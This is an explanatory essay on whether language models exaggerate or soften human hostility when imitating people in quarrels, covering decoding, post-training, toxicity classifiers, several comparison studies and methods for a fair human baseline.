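# Why language models may exaggerate human conversational extremes rather than average them

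## How a language model imitates people, and why the result is not an average

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, so social scientists have begun to use such models as stand-ins for people. They describe a person and a situation to the model and ask what that person would say. Quarrels are hard to simulate this way. Some researchers have found the models' replies more hostile than human replies, and others have found them milder.

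In a supermarket car park, a passer-by filmed himself arguing with a driver over a parent-and-child space. Swearing and threats had already gone back and forth when a woman joined in with "Excuse me", followed by "Could you move please?" For the study *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, researchers gave ChatGPT the argument up to that point and asked for her most plausible response. It wrote: "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone." (This was not the rule: over the study's five disputes taken together, the people were ruder than ChatGPT.)

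A language model assigns probabilities to a whole range of replies and then produces one of them, without blending them. It can therefore produce the rude line even though it was built from the writing of a great many people. Its reply doesn't have to fall somewhere in the middle, less polite than this woman and less foul than the men she interrupted.

### From probabilities to a reply

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The probabilities of everything that could come next, given the text so far, form a conditional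 distribution. A model also gives probabilities to whole replies, since the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. After an insult, for example, a model gives some probability to an apology, some to a shrug and some to an insult in return.

The probabilities come from training on real text. The program estimates the next word, compares its estimate with the word a person actually wrote, and adjusts its internal numbers to make that word more probable. After trillions of such steps, the developers have a base model, which does little besides continue text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers, notes that a base model treats even an instruction as text to continue and reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including abuse.

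Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on what Jurafsky and Martin describe as a dataset of instructions, each with an appropriate response. Often, people then rank alternative replies to the same prompt, and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable. ChatGPT has been through both stages, so its probabilities for the woman in the car park reflect human writing as reshaped by post-training. A gap between her words and ChatGPT's could have arisen in the base model's training or in post-training.

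Decoding is the rule that picks each word from the model's probabilities. The program can draw at random, so that a word with a probability of 0.44 comes up about 44 times in 100, or it can always take the most likely word. A setting called temperature moves between these two methods. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) explains that a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a temperature near 0 gives almost all the probability to the most likely word, and a temperature above 1 raises the probability of unlikely words. Not every model lets the user set the temperature. According to Barolo, GPT-5 no longer does.

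The model predicts each word from the text so far, including the words it has already picked. In a quarrel, a reply that opens with "Jesus" is much more likely to continue with "get a grip" than with "could you move please", so an early word can commit the whole reply to being rude or polite.

### Seventy calm replies and thirty insults

Suppose someone insults 100 people in the same way. Seventy answer calmly and thirty insult back. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the calm people all give the same reply and the angry people all give the same insult.

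Training pushes a base model towards these shares. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever actually came next. If the model gives the insult a probability *p*, its average penalty over the hundred cases is

−0.3 ln *p* − 0.7 ln(1 − *p*)

This loss is smallest at *p* = 0.3, where it is about 0.61. A compromise of *p* = 0.5 gives 0.69. Nearly ruling out the insult, at *p* = 0.01, gives 1.39, because each of the thirty insults then adds a large penalty. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes log loss as a measure of coverage because a model can score well only by covering as much of the real range as possible. Real models only approximate this ideal. In training they always continue genuine text, one word at a time, but in use they continue their own output, and small errors accumulate.

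If the model answers the insult 100 times and decoding samples from the probabilities as they stand, about 30 of the answers are insults, as with the people. If decoding always takes the most likely reply, none are. If the shares were reversed, so that 70 people insulted back and 30 stayed calm, the same rule would produce 100 insults. It removes the minority reply, whether hostile or calm. Settings between these two shrink the minority without removing it. With the original shares, and treating each reply as a single choice, a temperature of 0.5 would leave about 16 insults in 100.

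Over many samples, a model that imitates people faithfully produces the same share of insults as they do, and the same average hostility. No single answer has that average hostility, because each is either "I'm sorry you see it that way" or "idiot". A lukewarm remark halfway between the two would be a third reply, which none of the hundred people gave. We also can't infer from the figure of 30 in 100 how any individual behaves, because it would be the same if thirty people always insulted back or if everybody did so three times in ten.

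Barolo lists a "bias toward average outputs" among the limitations of language models, and explains it as a leaning towards patterns that are typical of the training text, at the expense of rare ones. "Typical" describes this bias better than "average", which can mislead here. A model that favours the typical reply is milder than people in situations where most of them keep their temper, and more hostile where most of them lose it.

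Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran nearly the same 70/30 test, with letters instead of quarrels. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and repeated the request 200 times at temperature 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered only B. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the collapse occurred because those probabilities were already concentrated on one answer.

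The evidence from the 70/30 task is mixed on whether post-training was responsible. Jang and colleagues compared three smaller models with their base versions. The base versions of Mistral and Qwen missed the target shares by 3 and 8 percentage points, while both tuned versions missed by 30, the same error as a model that always answers A. Llama's base version missed by 15 points, but its tuned version missed by only 2. The task was also artificial, since the prompt stated the target and involved no anger. In a real conversation, the odds of each reply to an insult aren't stated, and a model could be better or worse at matching them.

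This makes the model's car-park line seem less strange. The researchers asked the model for the *most plausible* response, meaning the mode, or single most probable reply. The woman's "Excuse me" was one sample from the range of things people say when they walk into a shouting match. Perhaps most people in her place would have been ruder. Comparing one human reply with one model reply cannot settle that, and showing that the model is too hostile would require many of both.

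### What a toxicity score is

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so large comparisons usually use a classifier, a program that sorts text, to rate them. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also separately scores insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

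In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API. They point out that its score reflects the classifier's confidence that a comment is toxic, calculated as if half of all comments were toxic. The score does not measure severity, how common such comments are, or the share of human raters who would agree, so 0.8 does not mean twice as hostile as 0.4. They also found that the human raters whose judgements trained the classifier were given looser instructions than the published definition. Under the definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions required only one of the two. So if a model's replies average 0.2 and the human ones 0.1, the model has produced more text that the classifier scores as likely to be toxic, but its insults were not necessarily worse.

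The classifier also scores each text without its context, so "Excuse me" gets the same score whether it comes from a stranger with a pram or someone trying to start a fight. Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge, and it probably misses some of the sarcasm in quarrels too. Many researchers then convert the score to a yes or no using a cut-off that varies between studies, often without explanation.

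The service used for many of the older results will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, new studies will have to score both the human replies and the model's replies with another classifier.

### Three things that "more extreme" can mean

Even with a perfect measure of hostility, "more extreme" can mean three things. The average reply can be more hostile. The replies can cluster around one hostile reply, with less variety than people show. Or the distribution can have a heavier tail, with threats and the worst abuse coming up more often. The figures below come from an invented example in which raters score 100 replies from each source for hostility, giving 0.1 to a calm reply, 0.24 to a sarcastic jab, 0.5 to an insult and 0.9 to a threat.

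| Source of the replies | Calm | Jab | Insult | Threat | Average hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Model with a higher average | 45 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 0.34 |
| Model with a narrower range | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model with a heavier tail | 75 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0.24 |

Each of these models is extreme in only one of the three ways. A researcher who compared only the averages would notice the model that insults people twice as often, but would accept the other two as accurate imitations. One of those two takes a jab at everybody, including in the seventy cases where a human would have stayed calm. The other threatens twice as often as people do, but its average doesn't show this because it also stays calm a little more often.

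The kinds can appear together in real data. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models wrote replies in place of real social media users. Perspective scored about 5% of those users' own comments as toxic. Models that saw none of a user's earlier tweets produced few toxic replies. When the prompt included sample tweets, Google's Gemini models often exceeded the human level. The scores of Gemini's replies also formed a sharp peak, which suggests that the replies clustered around the most toxic sample tweets instead of reflecting the samples in proportion. That would combine a higher average with a narrower range.

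A model can also exaggerate a trait in one part of its output but not in another. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares a simulated forum with Voat, a site similar to Reddit. The simulated opening posts had an average toxicity score of 0.116, against 0.031 for the real ones, but the simulated comments were less toxic than Voat's.

### Where an excess could come from

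Researchers can test four explanations, and more than one may be true. Decoding may favour the likeliest reply, which in a heated exchange may be a hostile one. Post-training may have moved most of the probability onto a few replies before decoding begins. The training text may be more hostile than ordinary talk, because people write things online that they wouldn't say face to face. Or a hostile reply may fit the prompt, the description of the persona and the earlier turns of the quarrel.

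## Studies that compared the hostility of models with that of people

Researchers comparing the hostility of models with that of people have reached different conclusions, using different tasks and scoring methods. ChatGPT was milder on average than the people in filmed arguments about parking. Two Google models imitating users on X wrote toxic replies more often than those users did, but only after seeing samples of their tweets. Four models that acted out a dispute over an online purchase scored higher for anger than people did, although the classifier also gave high anger scores to civil complaints. Other researchers found the models too polite in everyday social media replies.

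### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

The supermarket argument is one of five parking disputes in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*. People at the scene filmed the disputes and put them on YouTube, labelled as "rude" or "nasty", so the human baseline comes from people who were already losing their tempers. At every turn, the researchers gave ChatGPT the real conversation up to that point and asked for "the most plausible response", so its own replies never changed the course of an argument.

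The researchers scored every turn, human or generated, with a formula:

impoliteness = 2 × impolite constructions + impolite words + personalisation + scaled word count

A construction is a stock pattern for being rude, such as "you should be ashamed". Rudeness aimed at "you" gets an extra point for personalisation. Before length is counted, "idiot" scores 3 (2 for the construction and 1 for the word), "fucking idiot" 4 and "you fucking idiot" 5. The score then adds the turn's length in words, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. In one dispute, a bystander told a driver that her mouth was disgusting and that she ought to be ashamed. That turn had two constructions, two impolite words, a "you" and 24 words, and it scored about 9.5. A bare "No" scored −1.3 because it was so short.

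The fitted averages were 1.57 for people and 1.04 for ChatGPT. The difference of 0.53 has a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.08 to 0.97, so it could be anything from almost nothing to about one swear word per turn. These limits come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.04 and 0.73, which the appendix reports for a different quantity. Swearing explains much of the difference, since people used about 0.38 impolite words per turn and ChatGPT about 0.12.

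About 27% of ChatGPT's turns contained sarcasm, insinuation or another indirect insult, compared with 9% of the human turns. When one man asked another how he would like his glasses splattered all over his face, the real reply was a short burst of obscenity. ChatGPT's reply was "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" The formula gives no points for sarcasm, so a line like this gets a low score. But the paper cites earlier, small-scale work in which people judged unconventional insults to be more impolite than stock ones, other things being equal. If ordinary readers had rated the disputes, the gap might have been smaller or even reversed.

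The researchers interpret ChatGPT's heavy use of sarcasm as a compromise that lets it retaliate without breaking the limits set by post-training. They asked ChatGPT to explain each reply, and its explanations fit this interpretation. For example, it wrote that mockery avoided further escalation. But these explanations are also generated text, not a record of how ChatGPT produced its replies, so the interpretation remains a guess.

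The finding that best fits the idea of a hostile model is that ChatGPT's score rose over time, by about 0.08 points per turn. Its replies came to include "you speccy little gobshite" and "I swear I'll key your fucking car", and according to the abstract, AI can learn to be verbally violent. The main text gives the interval for the rise as 0.1 to 0.14, which can't be right because it excludes the estimate. The appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14. Over fifteen turns, the score would rise by about 1.2 points, but the true figure could be as low as 0.15 or as high as 2.1.

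This rise doesn't mean that ChatGPT became more impolite than people. The researchers fitted the trend to ChatGPT's turns alone, and their earlier work on the same recordings had found that people's impoliteness also rose. ChatGPT's fitted line starts at 0.71 and passes the human average of 1.57 at around the eleventh turn, but that average includes people's calmer early turns. Late replies from ChatGPT need to be compared with late replies from people, and the published figures don't allow that.

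ChatGPT itself did not change during a dispute, but the transcript it was continuing grew longer and nastier. On average, its replies were about as impolite as the turns they answered, and so were people's. The estimated difference between ChatGPT and people in how closely they matched the previous turn was 0.10, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.65, which is too wide to establish that they match equally well.

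ChatGPT was ruder than the real speakers at some turns. For example, where the woman in the supermarket car park politely asked a man to move, ChatGPT's version included "You don't own the car park, mate." But even a perfect imitator would be ruder than the real speaker at some turns and politer at others, so the ruder turns are not evidence of excess hostility unless they are compared with the politer ones.

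The study did not find that ChatGPT's replies were more hostile on average than people's. The researchers could not tell whether its replies had a narrower range or a heavier tail, because they compared one reply per turn and would have needed many replies to the same turn. They also knew which turns were ChatGPT's when they scored them, although the scorers agreed well with one another on a sample of the data. At certain points ChatGPT asked them to confirm that the insults were for an academic project and would cause no real harm, and its later replies may have been freer as a result. OpenAI has said that the model was GPT-4o, which it has since withdrawn.

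### Imitating users of social media

Social media allows a closer comparison, because researchers can show a model the same post that a real person answered. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* does this for 1,186 people who discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. For each of about 3,900 real replies, six models answered the same tweet, writing as the same user, in no more than 100 characters. The models were a larger and a smaller one from each of Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3), Mistral and DeepSeek.

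The researchers tested each model with two prompts. The short one gave only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 for the left to 1 for the right. The long one instead gave the user's name, profile text and 30 earlier tweets. The researchers counted a reply as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.6, the same cut-off used for the human figure of about 5%. The paper names only Gemini and Gemma as exceeding that figure, and only with the long prompt.

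The share of replies above a single cut-off can rise because all the replies become somewhat ruder or because a few mild ones turn vicious, so it can't be used to tell which happened. The researchers also ranked each generated reply by toxicity among the 30 tweets in its prompt. If a model's replies had the same distribution of toxicity as those tweets, the ranks would spread evenly and average near the 50th percentile. For nearly all the models, the centre was higher. The larger Mistral and DeepSeek models show the shift clearly, although neither is among the models named as passing 5%. This is possible because a reply can be ruder than most of a mild-mannered user's tweets and still score far below 0.6.

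One weakness of the ranks as evidence is that people may well write more sharply when they answer a provocative tweet than in their other tweets. It would be fairer to compare the model's rank with the rank of each user's *real* reply among the same 30. If the real replies also tended to land around, say, the 65th percentile, a model that landed there would be imitating people correctly.

The models also exaggerated features other than hostility. DeepSeek's larger model used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and hashtags such as #MAGA appeared 10 to 15 times as often. When DeepSeek imitated politically neutral users, 71% of its replies were neutral with the short prompt but only 13% with the long one. The models seem to have exaggerated whatever was most distinctive in a user's tweets, which would include rudeness if the user was often rude. If so, the cause of the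 extra hostility may not be specific to anger.

The paper attributes the exaggeration to training, which it says gives extra weight to striking political words because they are good predictors of the text around them. The researchers didn't test this, and it is hard to reconcile with how training works. As the example of the thirty insults showed, log loss penalises a model for giving a reply either more or less than its true share. A word can be very informative about its neighbours without log loss rewarding the model for overusing it. The exaggeration could as easily come from post-training, or from the prompt, which asked the models to reply "according to your profile".

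Other work on the same kind of replies suggests the opposite. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a program could tell model replies from human ones. They had nine models write one-sentence replies in place of users of X, Bluesky (a similar network) and Reddit's politics forum. The study covered 801 users with 20 replies each, although the 59 Bluesky users were groups of similar accounts. When the prompt included a description of the user, the program could tell model and human replies apart at least 85% of the time.

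To find out which features distinguished the models' writing from people's, Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on simple measures such as word length, number of emojis and a toxicity score from another program. Toxicity was among the most useful features on all three networks. This result alone doesn't show whether the models or the people were more toxic, because a difference in either direction would help the classifier, and the paper reports only how useful the feature was.

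*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), which Pagan also co-wrote, cites the earlier result as evidence that language models write much less toxic text than people do, especially models built as assistants. In ordinary replies, then, the models were less toxic than people.

Pagan and colleagues also tried to make the models more lifelike. They added ten of the user's own replies to the prompt, then related earlier posts, and finally trained the models further on the human data. The best combination for each model typically made its replies about ten percentage points harder to detect. Toxicity still helped distinguish the models' replies from people's. For X and Reddit, it became more important relative to other features because hashtags and emojis no longer set the models' replies apart, not necessarily because the gap in toxicity grew.

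The small Gemma 3 was tested both in this study and in the one of election tweets, where its share of toxic replies on X exceeded the human share once it had seen 30 of a user's tweets. Pagan and colleagues also showed it sample replies, and it might have become more toxic than people there too. Their importance score would be much the same if the samples had changed a model from too mild to equally too rude. Comparing the average toxicity for each model and prompt with the human average would show whether this happened.

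Some human readers also noticed that models were too polite. Bouleimen and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, write artificial Reddit conversations under the same posts as real ones, with the same length and structure. They asked the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no personas. In 1,205 comparisons, 203 people tried to pick out the real conversation and succeeded 61% of the time. Among the judges who were right at least 80% of the time, about half said they were helped by the tone, by which the researchers mean a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour. Another clue, mentioned by 14%, was excessive politeness, and the researchers also recorded remarks about the absence of swearing.

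These remarks are weaker evidence than a direct count, because people are often wrong about how they reached a decision and 14% of this group is only about eight people. Still, the remarks are consistent with the toxicity scores.

The Reddit results seem to disagree with those from the parking disputes, where ChatGPT was three times as likely as people to be sarcastic or to insult someone indirectly. This may be because people are sarcastic less often in parking disputes than on Reddit. Someone shouting in a car park uses a stock insult, and the parking study suggests that the heat of the moment leaves little room for anything cleverer, while Reddit users have time to be sarcastic. A model that used the same amount of sarcasm everywhere could therefore be more sarcastic than people in the car park and less sarcastic than people on Reddit.

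The models in all these studies wrote as somebody else, so the results don't show how a model responds when a user is rude to the assistant itself. Quan and Chen (2025) tested this in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* by sending ChatGPT impolite prompts. It became less engaged than it was with polite ones, but not clearly rude. A model can therefore be mild in its own voice and still write a convincing threat in the role of an angry driver.

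### A dispute over a basketball jersey

The largest excess in hostility comes from an experiment in which models argued with copies of themselves. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) started from 248 written dialogues between pairs of people who had acted out a quarrel for an earlier project. In the quarrel, a buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and is unhappy with what arrived, but the seller insists it was as advertised. Each has posted a damaging review of the other, and they must settle the refund, the reviews and the apologies.

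Four models then played both parts, in 250 dialogues each, at a temperature of 1. The researchers gave every simulated buyer and seller a personality made up of 15 adjectives, three for each of the "Big Five" traits, with words such as "very" and "a bit" to set the strength. They drew the personalities so that the mix of traits resembled the mix among the human participants. As assigned, the simulated group was therefore no more bad-tempered than the human one.

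Kwon and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognise emotions in conversation to give each message an anger score from 0 to 1, then averaged the scores over each dialogue. They report each model's difference from the human average of 0.286, so the averages below are those differences added to 0.286.

| Who was arguing | Average anger score | Dialogues in which someone walked away | Average number of rounds |
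|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.286 | 13% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.469 | 22% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.472 | 18% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.498 | 53% | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.653 | 0% | 7.3 |

All four gaps are far too large to be chance. The models' dialogues also stayed closer to one level of anger, whereas some pairs of people were furious and others barely angry. GPT-4.1 varied the most of the models. Taken at face value, these results mean that the models had a higher average level of anger than people and a narrower range.

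But anger differs from hostility, and some of the scores are odd. Kwon and colleagues print one of Claude's dialogues with a score for each message. A message in which the buyer writes "I appreciate you offering to remove your review" and then asks for an apology scores 0.87, while one in which the seller bluntly writes "I can't apologize when I delivered exactly what was advertised" scores only 0.15. Averaged in the same way as the others, the whole dialogue scores 0.66, almost exactly Claude's overall figure. Yet its only name-calling, such as "LIAR AND A CROOK", is quoted from reviews the two had already posted, so a dialogue can reach Claude's typical level of anger without any new insults from either side.

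Two other results suggest that Claude's dialogues were less hostile than its anger score implies. The simulated buyers and sellers almost never walked away, whereas 13% of the human disputes ended that way. The researchers also sorted what each side said by its purpose, and one of their categories, "power", covers threats and accusations. Of the four models, Claude came closest to people in its mix of purposes, and the researchers mention its use of power as one of the points of likeness. So the model with the highest anger score made threats and accusations in roughly the human proportion. (GPT-4.1 did the sorting, and it was right about 81% of the time on a sample that people had checked.)

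The human side of the comparison is also limited, because the participants were role-playing and the sick nephew and the jersey were not real. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that role-play may not reflect real disputes. Some participants probably put little feeling into it, while a model given a story about a dying child and a ruined reputation will bring up both in message after message. Real customers with money at stake might be angrier than any of the models. The experiment does show that models express more grievance than people acting out the same quarrel, and do so more uniformly.

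### A simulated forum

In the studies described so far, each model imitated a person in a single exchange or dialogue. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* simulated a whole community, the technology section of the defunct forum Voat. It ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 days each, and compared the results with 30 separate months of the real forum. Few simulations of this kind have been repeated at all, and the repeats make it unlikely that one unusual run explains the outcome.

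The simulated forum was more toxic than Voat, with an average score of 0.143 against 0.119, and the 99% confidence intervals don't overlap. (These scores come from a classifier other than Perspective API, so they can't be compared with the figures for X.) The opening posts account for all of the difference, since the simulated comments were milder than Voat's, at 0.161 against 0.189. Comments on Voat were about six times as toxic as the posts they answered, compared with only 1.4 times in the simulation.

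Comments are more relevant than posts to how models behave in a quarrel, because a comment is a reply to somebody. In comments, the simulated users were less hostile than people. This doesn't show in the overall average, which is a good reason to report posts and comments separately.

Part of the gap in the opening posts may come from how the simulation was set up. To share a news story, a simulated user reads the article and writes commentary to go with the link. If many real Voat posts were little more than a headline, they would score as mild even if the people who posted them were angry. The researchers suspect that the personas, the instructions for writing a post and the choice of links contributed to the gap.

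The researchers also designed the simulation to produce some hostility. They chose a version of a Mistral model without the usual restrictions because, they explain, ordinary assistants tend towards politeness and agreement. They gave each simulated user a right-of-centre political identity and a stated level of toxicity, which was "moderately" for 5% of users and "no" or "absolutely no" for the rest. In shorter trial runs, neutral personas cut the average toxicity by nearly half. The higher average therefore depends on the researchers' choice of model and personas, and is weak evidence of how an ordinary assistant would behave.

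In the simulation, toxicity didn't rise as a thread got deeper, once the researchers had allowed for the difference between opening posts and comments. That isn't surprising, because the simulated users had no memory and saw at most the last three items in a thread. In the parking disputes, ChatGPT could see the whole argument, and its impoliteness did grow. Escalation may depend on how much of the quarrel the model can read, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

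### The age of the models

All the models in these comparisons came out between 2023 and 2025, and several generations have followed. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has studied how much newer models swear, but it didn't include a human baseline, so its results can't show whether those models swear more or less than people.

These figures may not hold for current models, because developers change their post-training from one version to the next. Even models of the same age differed widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap in anger was twice that of GPT-4.1 in the same dispute, and only some of the models that imitated X users had a higher share of toxic replies than people did. Much of the human material is public, including the jersey dialogues, the election tweets and the Voat archive, so a researcher could give a new model the same tasks and score its replies and the human ones together.

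## How to establish that a model is more hostile than people

To test whether a model answers insults more harshly than people do, a researcher has to choose which people to compare it with, put both in the same situations, find a measure that treats both alike, collect enough replies and compare their whole range. A mistake at any of these steps can make the model seem more hostile than people when it isn't, or hide a real difference. She should decide how to handle each step before reading the model's replies, because a memorable insult makes it tempting to choose a comparison that confirms the impression it left.

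### Choosing the human baseline

People's hostility varies with place and time. In *Social media users experience more political hostility* (2026), Bor, Marie and colleagues surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries about political discussion online. In most of Western Europe, respondents came across hostility towards people like themselves less than once a month, while in Turkey the average was close to two or three times a month. Rasmussen and Petersen found in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (2023) that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 US election year. If the human replies come from a calm month and the model is answering posts from an angry one, the difference in hostility may reflect the news rather than the model.

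The setting also matters. Bor and colleagues cite surveys in which people consistently describe political discussion as more hostile online than face to face. Yet in their own survey, people's reports of being hostile online were strongly linked to their reports of being hostile offline in every country. Going online may therefore mainly expose more people to the few who are already hostile, rather than make most people much nastier.

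If a few people write most of the hostile comments, the human rate of hostility depends on whether the researcher averages over comments or over people. In a forum with 100 users, for example, 90 might write one civil comment each, while the other ten each write nine comments, three of them hostile. Of the 180 comments, 30 are hostile, or 17%, but the average user is hostile in only 3.3% of their comments. A model that is hostile in 10% of its replies is therefore less hostile than the forum's comments overall, but three times as hostile as its average user.

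Records of face-to-face, online and laboratory quarrels are each biased in a different way. Recordings like those of the parking disputes contain real anger, but people tend to film and share the worst arguments. Online replies are plentiful, but they come only from people who chose to answer, while a model in an experiment usually has to answer every time. In a laboratory, everyone faces the same provocation and the researcher can count those who would rather say nothing, but the participants have little at stake, as in the role-play about the jersey. A model could therefore be both milder than drivers in a car park and angrier than volunteers acting out a dispute. Researchers who claim that a model is too hostile have to say which people they are comparing it with, and these should be the people the model is meant to represent.

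### Matching the situations

Research on image generation provides a good example of an excess that largely vanished after proper matching. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. They asked it for pictures of people in 62 occupations, with prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then compared the percentage of women in its pictures (*G*) with the percentage in the training pictures whose captions named the same occupation (*T*). Their measure was how much further the program's pictures were from an even split:

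amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of those in the generated ones, so the model amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points. The amplification was puzzling because training pushes a model to match its data.

Differences between the captions and the prompts explained much of the amplification. People mention gender more often when it is unexpected. They mentioned it in 68% of the captions for female mechanics and 30% of those for male mechanics. Seshadri and colleagues never mentioned it in their prompts. Women appeared in 40% of the engineer pictures whose captions gave a gender, but in only 10% of those whose captions didn't, the same share as in the generated pictures. When the researchers left out the captions that mentioned gender, the average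 amplification fell to 8.66 points. It fell to 4.35 when they also kept only the captions worded most like their prompts.

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts, and the amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the amplification, since many of those captions state the gender. For captions that don't, the amplification was 2.05 points. Some amplification remained, but it was a small fraction of what the first comparison had suggested.

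A model's replies to insults should be compared with people's replies to insults, not with all the replies in a forum. Suppose a forum contains 900 replies to civil posts, 5% of them hostile, and 100 replies to insults, 40% of them hostile. Overall, 8.5% of the replies are hostile. If a researcher gives a model only insults to answer and 40% of its replies are hostile, the model is as hostile as the people who answered insults. A researcher who compared it with the whole forum might report that it is nearly five times as hostile as people.

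For a fair comparison, the model should be given everything the person saw, including the earlier turns, with the same room to reply and the option of staying silent. Small differences can remain even in careful designs. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, for example, limited the models' replies to 100 characters when the platform allowed 280, which may have left less room to soften a remark. Prompt wording can also affect the results. Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work", so it is safer to average over several wordings.

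A model may also have read the human quarrel during training, so its reply could partly repeat what people said. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out for a survey in Baltimore. They had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions in the role of earlier respondents, and publicly registered its answers before anyone had asked residents the questions. A study of quarrels could rule it out by collecting the model's replies before the human ones, or by using arguments that took place after the model's training ended.

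### Checking the classifier on both kinds of reply

Every classifier makes mistakes. If *h* is the true share of hostile replies, the share that a classifier flags is

flagged share = hit rate × *h* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *h*)

where the hit rate is the share of hostile replies that it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Take a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 10% of the human replies and 20% of the model's are hostile, the classifier flags 12.5% and 20%. The real gap of 10 points has shrunk to 7.5, but it still points the right way.

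A classifier can make a model look more hostile than people if its error rates differ between the two. Suppose that 10% of replies from each are hostile and that the classifier detects 80% of those. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 5% of the non-hostile human replies but 15% of the model's, because it mistakes something in the model's style for hostility. It then flags 12.5% of all the human replies and 21.5% of all the model's, a 9-point difference caused entirely by the classifier's errors.

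Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found an error of this kind in language models that label comments. They used 1.25 million comments from news sites, most of which at least four people had rated. Among the comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, flagged 12% of those without "you" or similar words such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

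This error made online discussions appear to escalate when they didn't. People address one another more often deeper in a thread, and under Haiku's labels the share of toxic comments rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas under the human ratings it fell by 0.12 points. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person throughout a sample of the threads, two thirds of the distortion disappeared. Showing Haiku the comment being answered made the distortion larger, and so did telling it that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself.

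Quarrels are full of "you", so a labeling model may treat the word itself as a sign of hostility. A model that addresses its opponent more often than people do could then look more hostile than it is. Haiku didn't make this error in one set of conversations between people and chatbots, where it was no more likely to flag harmless turns that contained "you" than those that didn't. Because the error occurs in some datasets and not others, researchers have to test for it in their own.

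A classifier can have good overall accuracy and still make more mistakes on the model's replies than on people's. If there are equally many of each, a classifier that is right about 95% of the human replies and 85% of the model's is right 90% of the time overall. Yue and Vance show a similar problem with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. They proved that, on their news comments, a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, even if it flagged the right number of comments.

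Some evidence suggests that classifiers do worse on machine text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) checked Perspective's ratings by hand and agreed with them on 88 of 100 human texts and 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2. These samples are small and GPT-2 is an old OpenAI model. But *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports a related problem with models that developers have made less toxic. Among the outputs that Perspective scored highest, its scores differed substantially from human ratings, and the paper treats these cases as false positives. Post-training also makes assistants milder, so a larger share of the replies that a classifier flags may be false positives.

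Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long reply didn't affect the score. Its makers also retrained it without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Researchers should therefore score human text and model replies with the same version of the same classifier, rather than compare new replies with a human figure from an old paper.

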